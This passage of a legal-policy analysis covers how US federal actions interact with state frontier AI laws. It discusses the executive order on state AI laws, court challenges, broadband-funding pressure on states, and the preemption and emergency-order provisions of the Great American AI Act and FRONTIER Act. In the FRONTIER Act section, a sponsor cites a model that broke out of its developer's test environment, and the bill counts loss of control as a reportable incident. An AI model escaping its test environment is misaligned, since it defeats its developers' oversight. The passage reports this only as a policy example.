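States could still enforce a shared federal rule differently. Suppose federal law required an "adequate" safety framework. Texas might accept a short, general document like the one Bullock attributes to xAI, while California sued over it. The company would then have to satisfy California, much as it would if California had written a stricter law. Federal regulations that specified exactly what a framework must contain would reduce these differences, which is another reason to value the rulemaking capacity Bullock wants.

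The case for a single enforcer is strongest for emergency orders to suspend a model. Officials may have to act within hours on classified evidence, and an order from any state could affect customers in every other state. Congress could leave those orders to one federal office and let state attorneys general enforce the reporting, publication and audit rules. But if that office ignored a dangerous model, no state could order the model suspended.

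## Can the president stop state enforcement without Congress?

Congress can displace state AI laws by statute, but in 2025 it dropped a proposed moratorium on them. President Trump turned instead to the executive branch, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs several agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it.

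| Section | Instruction | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10 | The Justice Department joined one lawsuit by xAI and supported another |
| 4 | Commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | No list by late April |
| 5(a) | Commerce denies some broadband money to states on the list | March 11 | No notice by late April |
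| 5(b) | All agencies consider similar conditions on other grants | None | Unclear |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| 7 | The FTC explains when its own statute overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed statement in July |
| 8 | White House advisers recommend a law to Congress | None | Framework published in March |

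In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the agencies had missed all three March 11 deadlines. The missing Commerce list also delayed other steps, because it determines which states lose broadband money and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication.

The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The administration could try to put SB 53 in the second group because it makes developers publish their safety frameworks. A leaked draft of the order attacked SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." The signed version criticizes only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) still thought the administration would probably target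 SB 53.

Section 5(b) deals with enforcement most directly. Under it, agencies are to consider whether they can require a state, as a condition of a grant, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. The state would not have to repeal the law.

The order's exceptions limit only what the president's advisers may recommend to Congress. They cover child safety, data centers, the state's own use of AI and "other topics." The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the White House has said it won't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but that is a promise about how officials will use their discretion.

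### Why the order does not override state law

A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. Bullock notes that this order contains no claim to preempt state law. Under its final section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If California sued a developer for hiding an incident, the developer could not use the order as a defense.

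The president therefore needs a judge to find a state law invalid on some other ground, an agency with real authority over AI, or a state that gives in.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly interfere with it, even when Congress has passed no law. This principle is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The order lists it first among the arguments the task force could make, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has promoted it as a way to challenge state AI laws.

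The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California, which got almost all of its pork from other states, had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Producers complained that the state was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. The Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has effects outside the state. It said the doctrine is mainly meant to stop states from discriminating against outsiders to benefit local businesses.

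SB 53 is difficult to attack on that basis because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it affects most, are based in California. A state that exempted its own developers from an expensive safety rule would be much more vulnerable to such a challenge.

Challengers can still use the older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which six of the nine justices in *Ross* were willing to keep. Under that test, a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost in *Pike* because it required a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. Bullock points out that the Court distinguished this from safety regulation, where it has traditionally given states more room.

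Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer, but judges usually leave that kind of prediction to legislatures. The burden of these laws also looks modest, even by the industry's own estimate of the cost of a comparable federal reporting rule. California's proposed SB 27, which would limit computing power for research, would be easier to challenge.

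Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* adds that *Pike* cases depend heavily on facts, so even a weak challenge could last for years. But the state can normally keep enforcing its law in the meantime unless a judge blocks it.

### Can an agency preempt state law by itself?

The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI. Bullock cites the legal scholar Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but calls trying to base it on the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility." The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to open the proceeding the order requires and told Congress he was "open-minded on where that goes," as FedScoop reported.

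In December 2025, 23 attorneys general from both parties opposed an earlier FCC inquiry into preempting state AI laws. Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* lists those of Tennessee and Utah, two Republican-led states whose legislatures would soon hear from the White House about their own bills.

The FTC has firmer authority because it enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It released its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision let the president dismiss its commissioners at will. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

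1. AI companies lead customers to expect that a model will try to answer accurately and pursue the goals its users give it.
2. A company that secretly steers the model toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers.
3. A state law that pushes a company to do this conflicts with the federal ban on deception, so federal law may override it.

The theory resembles the Missouri attorney general's complaint about chatbots that ranked Trump last, except that here a federal agency would use it against a state law. Its weakest point is the word "secretly," because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers prominently what its model aims to do. If a company can obey the state law and disclose that it does so, it can comply with both laws. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to the federal ban on deception because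 state pressure makes hidden steering more likely, but Bullock found no earlier case in which the agency had used that ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

The statement would not help developers much against the frontier laws in any case, because reporting a stolen model or publishing a safety framework does not require a model to give a false answer.

### Free speech claims

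The First Amendment may be a more serious threat to frontier laws because they require companies to publish information. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Tennessee legislators that a bill requiring published safety plans would compel speech. NetChoice relied on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centers that California had ordered to post notices about state services.

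Courts are more tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its products. A report that someone gained access to a model's weights on a certain day seems to state such a fact. A company's assessment of how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe involves more judgment and is easier to present as opinion. A court could therefore uphold the requirement to report incidents but strike down part of the rules on safety frameworks.

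The closest test so far is a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the district court refused to block it and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Lawyers would also learn a lot about SB 53 from a ruling on whether a state can make a developer describe its training data.

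### Can Washington withhold money?

The broadband threat involves money from a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021. In June 2025, Commerce told states to choose cheaper bids, including from satellite companies, which left about $21 billion that states would not need to build networks. The order would deny a state its share of this "non-deployment" money if Commerce put one of that state's AI laws on the list.

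The federal government often attaches conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a condition must be clearly stated and should relate to the purpose of the money, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion. The Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for low-income people, could have lost all their existing Medicaid money. That money made up more than 10% of an average state's budget.

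The amounts at stake cast doubt on Manatt's expectation that *Sebelius* will favor the states. Missouri feared a one-time loss of about $900 million, a little under 2% of its roughly $50 billion annual budget. That is closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to the Medicaid money in *Sebelius*.

States have better arguments on the other conditions. A rule on AI incident reports has almost nothing to do with laying cable, whereas the drinking age in *Dole* was clearly related to road safety. More important, Congress wrote the condition in *Dole*, while here the president would be adding one to money Congress had already allocated. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island threw out a similar Transportation Department condition, which required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated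 the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

The broadband statute gives states less protection than they had in that case. Bullock notes that it exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act and limits court review under the statute mostly to corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around this by arguing that Commerce acted outside the statute altogether, but courts rarely accept that argument. A state could also win only after several years, while its rural households waited for broadband.

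### What the Justice Department has done in court

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law. It has instead supported xAI in Colorado and Minnesota.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to stop high-risk AI systems from discriminating unlawfully, for example in hiring or lending. On April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

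The United States joined the case on April 24, relying entirely on equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). It left the Commerce Clause argument, which the president's order had put first, to xAI.

The government was able to join the case quickly because it relied on equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an automatic right to join equal protection cases once the attorney general certifies that they are of general public importance, and the judge let it in the same day. The government probably could not use this right against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, because their rules on catastrophic risk do not treat people differently by race or sex.

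On April 27 a magistrate judge froze enforcement without deciding whether the law was valid. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint request from xAI, the federal government and Weiser. It works as follows:

- Weiser may not open even an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues.
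- xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the rules that implement the law.
- The freeze also covers any law that replaced or amended SB 24-205 in the same legislative session.

Under the order, Weiser cannot wait for the ruling and then sue over earlier violations. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI. SB 24-205 let only the attorney general enforce it, so one official's agreement was enough to stop enforcement against everyone.

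In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which requires companies to tell people when AI influences important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. Levy calls it a watered-down version of the original. The FTC still objects because the law could make AI companies liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction request from xAI and no ruling.

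Federal pressure may have encouraged the retreat, but Colorado also had its own reasons. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, disliked the original law enough to support federal preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the request for a freeze cited the chance that legislators would change the law anyway.

In May, Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department supported xAI with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its views without becoming a party (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). That support seems to conflict with the White House's promise to leave consumer and child protection laws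 alone.

On July 31 and again on September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. He found that xAI had not shown urgent, irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. In February, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to leave Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force after a challenger waited 16 months. A developer that asked for an emergency order against SB 53 now, more than a year after California enacted it, would also have to explain a long delay.

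### How a phone call changed Tennessee's frontier bill

The White House has had more success with legislators than with judges. Tennessee's SB 2171, sponsored by Republican state senator Ken Yager, began as a frontier safety bill like those in California and New York. According to NetChoice, it required detailed public safety plans, risk disclosures before a model's release and quarterly reports to the state attorney general. It had separate rules to protect children from chatbots.

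On April 7, 2026, Yager told a committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was deleting parts of the bill at its suggestion. He said the new version did not regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer. Only chatbots" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The bill died anyway on April 24, according to BillTrack50, although the House had passed its own version. The White House was clearly responsible for removing the frontier rules, but it is less clear why the rest of the bill failed.

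### Missouri and the $900 million

In Missouri, Republicans warned during a state Senate debate that a bill from a fellow Republican, Senator Joe Nicola, could cost the state its remaining broadband money. The bill would have made a person or organization, never the AI system, liable for any harm the system caused. One of the Republicans who gave the warning, Jamie Burger, read the president's entire order aloud. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law."

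Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports that the federal government had awarded Missouri $1.7 billion, but the state's approved plan for building networks cost only $814 million, leaving nearly $900 million. Missouri did not yet know whether it could keep that money even if it passed no AI law. Commerce had postponed its guidance on how states could spend leftover funds, and a US senator had proposed returning all $21 billion of them to the Treasury.

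Commerce had also not published its list, so nobody could tell whether Nicola's bill would have been on it. The uncertainty probably made the threat more effective, because a published standard would have let Nicola rewrite the bill to meet it or let the state challenge the standard in court. Instead, he called the White House, and an official told him the bill was too broad and some penalties were "a bit steep." Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Nicola was soon working on an 11th version and still waiting for a promised meeting with the White House's AI policy staff.

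### Where states gave way and where they didn't

| State | What happened in 2026 | Evidence of federal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Sponsor removed the frontier rules; the bill then died | Sponsor credited the White House |
| Nebraska | Legislators narrowed a frontier bill to chatbots | White House officials asked for changes |
| Utah | Frontier bill stalled | White House memo was "categorically opposed" |
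| Louisiana | Legislators dropped work on four bills | They cited White House opposition |
| Florida | House blocked the governor's AI bill | Speaker said Trump wanted federal regulation |
| Missouri | Liability bill stalled in the Senate | Senators cited the broadband money |
| Virginia | Democrats shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills | Broadband money was one of several concerns |

Most state AI bills fail in any year, so some of these would have failed without federal pressure. The evidence that the pressure mattered is strongest in Tennessee and Louisiana, where legislators said they had acted because of the White House. The Louisiana account comes from a Broadband Breakfast article copied on longform.social.

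Bullock predicted that the funding threat would work best in conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations, while rich states like California could afford to ignore it. That is roughly what happened, although Virginia's Democrats were also worried about the money. California did give way on a broadband bill, dropping a price cap for low-income households after Commerce officials warned that it could endanger the state's funding. That warning was more credible because price caps are much closer to the broadband program's purpose than AI safety is.

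California kept SB 53 in force and added two laws on AI auditors. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, with votes from members of the president's party. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent." Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed laws on chatbots, and by June legislators around the country had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

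The threats have therefore affected who will be able to enforce a frontier safety law, but they have not stopped anyone from enforcing one. All three states with such laws have Democratic attorneys general. Tennessee, Utah and Nebraska, which are Republican-led, could have joined them. Tennessee's attorney general would have received quarterly reports directly from developers, unlike California's.

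Those states can try again in 2027, because a phone call from the White House does not bind the next legislature. But a sponsor who reintroduces a frontier AI bill will face the same threat to the state's broadband money, and a court can't easily review that threat until Commerce acts on it.

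## What would the bills in Congress do to state enforcement?

Unlike President Trump's order, an act of Congress could make a state AI law unenforceable on the day the act took effect. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state laws regulating AI models and systems, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to object, partly because the moratorium did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

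The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that fall through the annual defense bill. In a November letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) accused technology companies of trying to "sneak" the provision in and urged Senate Democrats to oppose the bill. Thirty-six attorneys general also wrote to oppose the provision, and Congress left it out of the bill.

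The main proposals of 2026 combine preemption with federal duties for AI developers, and would let state attorneys general enforce those duties.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Who would enforce the federal rules | Who could block a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025) | Most laws regulating AI models or systems | 10 years | No federal rules to enforce | Nobody |
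| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | 3 years | US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in | Nobody, on grounds of danger alone |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in | Secretary of Commerce |

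### Where the bills stand after the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments on their Great American AI Act draft, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases. They then turned the parts concerning the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed the preemption. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party. As of early September, it had recorded no action since July 23, when the House referred the bill to two committees.

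Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. It also reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, had asked Congress to remove preemption from the plan.

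Democrats will still need Republican votes, because their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Before the election, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and the new seat count makes that even more likely.

The FRONTIER Act's July text may still change, since Trahan proposed revisions on November 19. Other proposals include a Senate draft reported in September, an outline for a SAFE AI Act, and a bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October, would override some state laws, but the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten.

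### What counts as regulating "development"?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws on what happens after deployment, as well as generally applicable laws such as those against fraud.

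The draft's effect is clear in some cases. It would block the limits on research computing power in California's proposed SB 27. It would allow a state ban on using AI to make fake nude images, because that ban concerns a model already in use.

SB 53 is harder because its duties apply at different times:

- The safety framework describes how a company tests and secures its models, mostly before release, so it is the part most exposed to preemption.
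- The short report on each new model is due when the company releases it, which California could call a deployment rule.
- An incident report might concern the theft of an unreleased model or harm from one already on sale.
- The protection for employees who report dangers regulates how companies treat their staff, and probably survives.

SB 53 restricts how companies develop models because it makes them follow the safety frameworks they publish. That would weaken an argument by California that the law only makes companies describe their safety practices and leaves them free to train models as they like. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. A court could also block SB 53's framework rules but let California keep some of the incident reporting.

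The word "specifically" adds to the uncertainty. The draft's findings describe its purpose as preempting state rules "specifically targeting" model development, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office uses similar language. A court that emphasized "targeting" might ask what a state law was trying to achieve, while one that emphasized "regulating" might look only at what the law makes developers do.

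Even "deploy" has two meanings. For the federal duties, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The preemption section requires only that the company make the model available "for use" and does not mention a third party in its definition. If a company let its own engineers use an unreleased model, California could argue that deployment had begun and that its rules on internal use still applied. The company would reply that people don't normally call an internal test deployment.

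### Could a state regulate sales instead?

A state might try to avoid preemption by regulating the release of a model instead of its training. Suppose California banned companies from offering any model in the state unless an outside laboratory had tested it every month during training. California would say it was regulating the model's release, but no company could meet the condition without changing how it developed the model.

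The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had made it illegal to slaughter pigs that could not walk or to sell their meat. The state defended the second rule as a regulation of sales, but the justices unanimously held that federal law preempted it. They reasoned that letting a state control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked would "make a mockery" of the federal bar on state requirements.

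California's monthly testing rule looks much like the pork rule. But under the Great American AI Act draft, the state would have an argument that it lacked in *Harris*, because the draft expressly protects state laws on the "deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products. A judge would have to decide whether this protects every condition on a sale, including one on how a company trains its models. If it did, the ban on regulating development would have very little effect.

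The Court in *Harris* also distinguished California's rule from state bans on slaughtering horses for food. Those bans kept a type of animal out of slaughterhouses, while California's rule governed how slaughterhouses handled pigs that had already arrived. By analogy, a state would have a better chance of defending a ban on selling any model that helps people build biological weapons than a rule on how often a company must test for that ability during training.

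Courts might not favor states when interpreting an express preemption clause. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that judges should focus on the wording of such a clause and not presume that state law survives.

The draft would also block more state law than it would replace. Its ban on state laws covers the development of "any" AI model and is not limited to catastrophic risk, but its main safety duties apply only to frontier developers. For example, the draft could block a state law requiring companies to test hiring software for racial discrimination before release, without creating a federal testing duty in its place. This supports Bullock's concern that the draft would block too many state laws.

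The ban and the federal duties on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, so the framework rules might operate for only two years. If Congress did nothing, states could probably enforce their old laws again once the ban expired, unless they had repealed them.

### The FRONTIER Act's shorter list

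The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not use the broad term "development" to decide which state laws to displace. It lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- disclosure of how they manage and test for catastrophic risks
- outside audits and assessments of that work
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

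States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws to protect children. They could also set conditions on the AI systems that they buy.

A discrimination test for hiring software would be much safer under this list, because such a test has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft. The praise is notable because Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which the bill is meant to displace.

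The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it is aimed at. The bill itself does not name them, and its use of the word "new" leaves room for argument. There are at least three ways to read it:

| What "new" might mean | Effect on existing state laws | Effect on a later state law |
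|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal act | They survive | Blocked |
| Going beyond what federal law requires | Matching duties survive; stricter ones do not | A copy of the federal rule survives |
| Any duty that a state imposes on these subjects | Blocked | Blocked |

The sponsors clearly intend a result close to the third reading, but under that reading the word "new" would have almost no effect. Judges usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and many give little weight to a sponsor's summary. California would therefore have a reasonable argument for continuing to enforce at least part of SB 53. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting "new" or defining it.

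The list is also broader than it first appears. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that courts could apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). The clause on incident reports supports this warning, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that they be catastrophic. This section of the bill also counts companies that build small models as AI developers. If a state required the maker of a medical chatbot to report dangerous advice to the state health department, the company could argue that the FRONTIER Act blocked the requirement.

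In another respect, the list may be narrower than its sponsors realized. It does not mention limits on computing power or orders to suspend a model, so two of the most intrusive powers proposed in California might avoid the express ban. The Great American AI Act draft would block SB 27's computing limits outright. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer challenging those limits would probably have to argue that they obstruct Congress's plan. The developer could cite a clause that protects state regulation of AI users only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers. That argument might succeed, but it would be odd for Congress to displace California's 15-day reporting deadline while leaving the state's power to halt research in doubt.

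### State attorneys general as federal enforcers

The FRONTIER Act would stop state attorneys general from enforcing much of their own states' frontier law but let them enforce federal law. An attorney general who opted in could receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department, sue for penalties and ask a court to order compliance. The number of states able to bring a frontier safety case could rise from three in January to 50.

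Those states would also be enforcing rules that are stronger in some respects. California and Illinois require a company to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report such incidents whether or not anyone is hurt, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had happened. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's test environment, calling this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

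The penalties could be much higher as well. Both SB 53 and the federal bill set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation. A developer that filed a report 100 days late could owe up to $100 million. The bill would also apply these penalties to every frontier developer, whereas California's apply only to large ones.

However, the states would depend on federal officials in several ways. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. State attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a state could argue that Congress had already given it the right to opt in, but it might have to win that argument in court before it could pursue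 a developer.

The Under Secretary could also reduce the number of companies the law covers. A "large" developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, or the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but could not lower them even as training became more efficient. They would have to consult the public and set the thresholds to cover developers that pose catastrophic risks, so a court could overturn an unreasonable exemption. But until it did, an exempted company might face neither the federal duties nor the state ones.

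The bill also gives the US attorney general priority in court. States must normally give notice before suing, and the US attorney general can join their cases. No state may sue over a violation while a federal case over it is pending, and if a state sues first, its case stops when federal prosecutors sue over the same violation.

Suppose California sued a developer for $100 million over a hidden incident. The Justice Department could file its own case a week later, freezing California's, and settle for $500,000. California's case would resume if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution of the merits, but a settlement might well count as binding. The children's privacy law has the same weakness, and the FRONTIER Act adds the power to freeze a case that a state has already filed. Congress could fix this by letting states continue their cases and deducting any federal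 penalty from what they could collect.

The June draft has almost the same rules on lawsuits and adds another obstacle. Information that a company gives CAISI under the center's general duties could not "be used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" the activity it concerns. Those duties include receiving audit results. A developer could therefore try to stop a state from using a damaging audit in court, even though another part of the draft lets state attorneys general receive audits. The FRONTIER Act doesn't repeat this restriction.

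State attorneys general could enforce only the duties that Congress wrote. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for its benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If the organization found that they didn't, the developer would have to describe its response, but the bill sets no penalty simply for releasing the model anyway. A state could sue over a late response or a false statement. Anyone who wanted to stop the release on safety grounds alone would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce.

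### The emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use by finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." This would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
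2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary decides within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

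The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately violate one could go to prison for up to ten years.

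The Secretary would have to describe the risk to the developer and send every order to Congress within three days. The public would see final orders, with sensitive details removed. These requirements are a clear improvement on Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the danger.

But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could take a model off the market for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a similar episode could begin and end without court review. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

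The bill tries to stop officials from going around these limits. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if one tried. But officials might give a different reason. Commerce could say that a model would help foreign spies, without claiming that more than 50 people might die or that damage might exceed $1 billion, and argue that export control law was still available.

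The Secretary would control almost every stage of the process. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, the government's specialist on AI security, but gives the Secretary "final authority," so the Under Secretary could not block or issue an order. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer. After a final order, a judge could limit the Secretary's power to act for bad reasons.

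The bill offers much less protection if the Secretary does nothing. An independent verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but the bill sets no deadline for an answer and does not require an order. Courts generally won't review a decision not to enforce. State attorneys general could not issue an emergency order themselves. They also could not ask a court to enforce an order that a developer was ignoring, because the bill leaves that to the US attorney general.

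Under Anthropic's bill, as The Next Web described it in October, the government could block a model only by first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could no longer suspend a model on weak evidence and then let the order lapse to avoid court. But the court would need to act very quickly in a real emergency, and it could not act unless the government asked. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a license.

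### A stricter audit law in 2028

Suppose Illinois decides in January 2028 that its annual audits are too weak and wants auditors chosen by the state to conduct them every three months. If Congress has passed nothing, Illinois can enact the law and defend it against any constitutional challenge. The House's 2025 moratorium would have blocked this until 2035.

Now suppose Congress had passed the Great American AI Act on March 1, 2027. Illinois could not require auditors to examine how a company trained its models or decided whether to release them. It could try to limit the audits to models already on the market, but the company would argue, as the meat producers did in *Harris*, that the state was really regulating what happened before release. If Congress did not renew the ban, Illinois could pass the full version from March 2030. In the meantime, large developers would need a licensed auditor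 to check their compliance and the quality of their safeguards, which is more than Illinois requires today.

If Congress had instead passed the FRONTIER Act on that date, Illinois could not impose the stricter audits, however "new" is read, because its law would be both later than the federal act and stricter. The ban would also have no end date. Illinois could ask the Under Secretary to tighten the federal requirements or ask Congress to change them. It could also refuse to buy AI systems from companies that did not accept quarterly audits, since the bill lets states set their own purchasing rules, but that would give it little influence over a developer that didn't need its business.

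Under the FRONTIER Act, preemption would start immediately, but the federal audits and assessments would start later. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit from March 2028, under rules close to those in Illinois. The stronger assessments, which judge whether safeguards are adequate, would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organization to do them. If that happened in June 2028, very large developers would have until June 2029 to hire a licensed organization. If the Under Secretary never issued a license, the duty would never begin. ARI expects the market for these assessments to take years to develop.

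Congress could solve this problem by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty was in operation. Illinois would then keep its current audits until the federal ones began, though it still could not make them stricter afterwards.

The Anthropic bill's effect on Illinois would depend on how the company rewrites the preemption clause.

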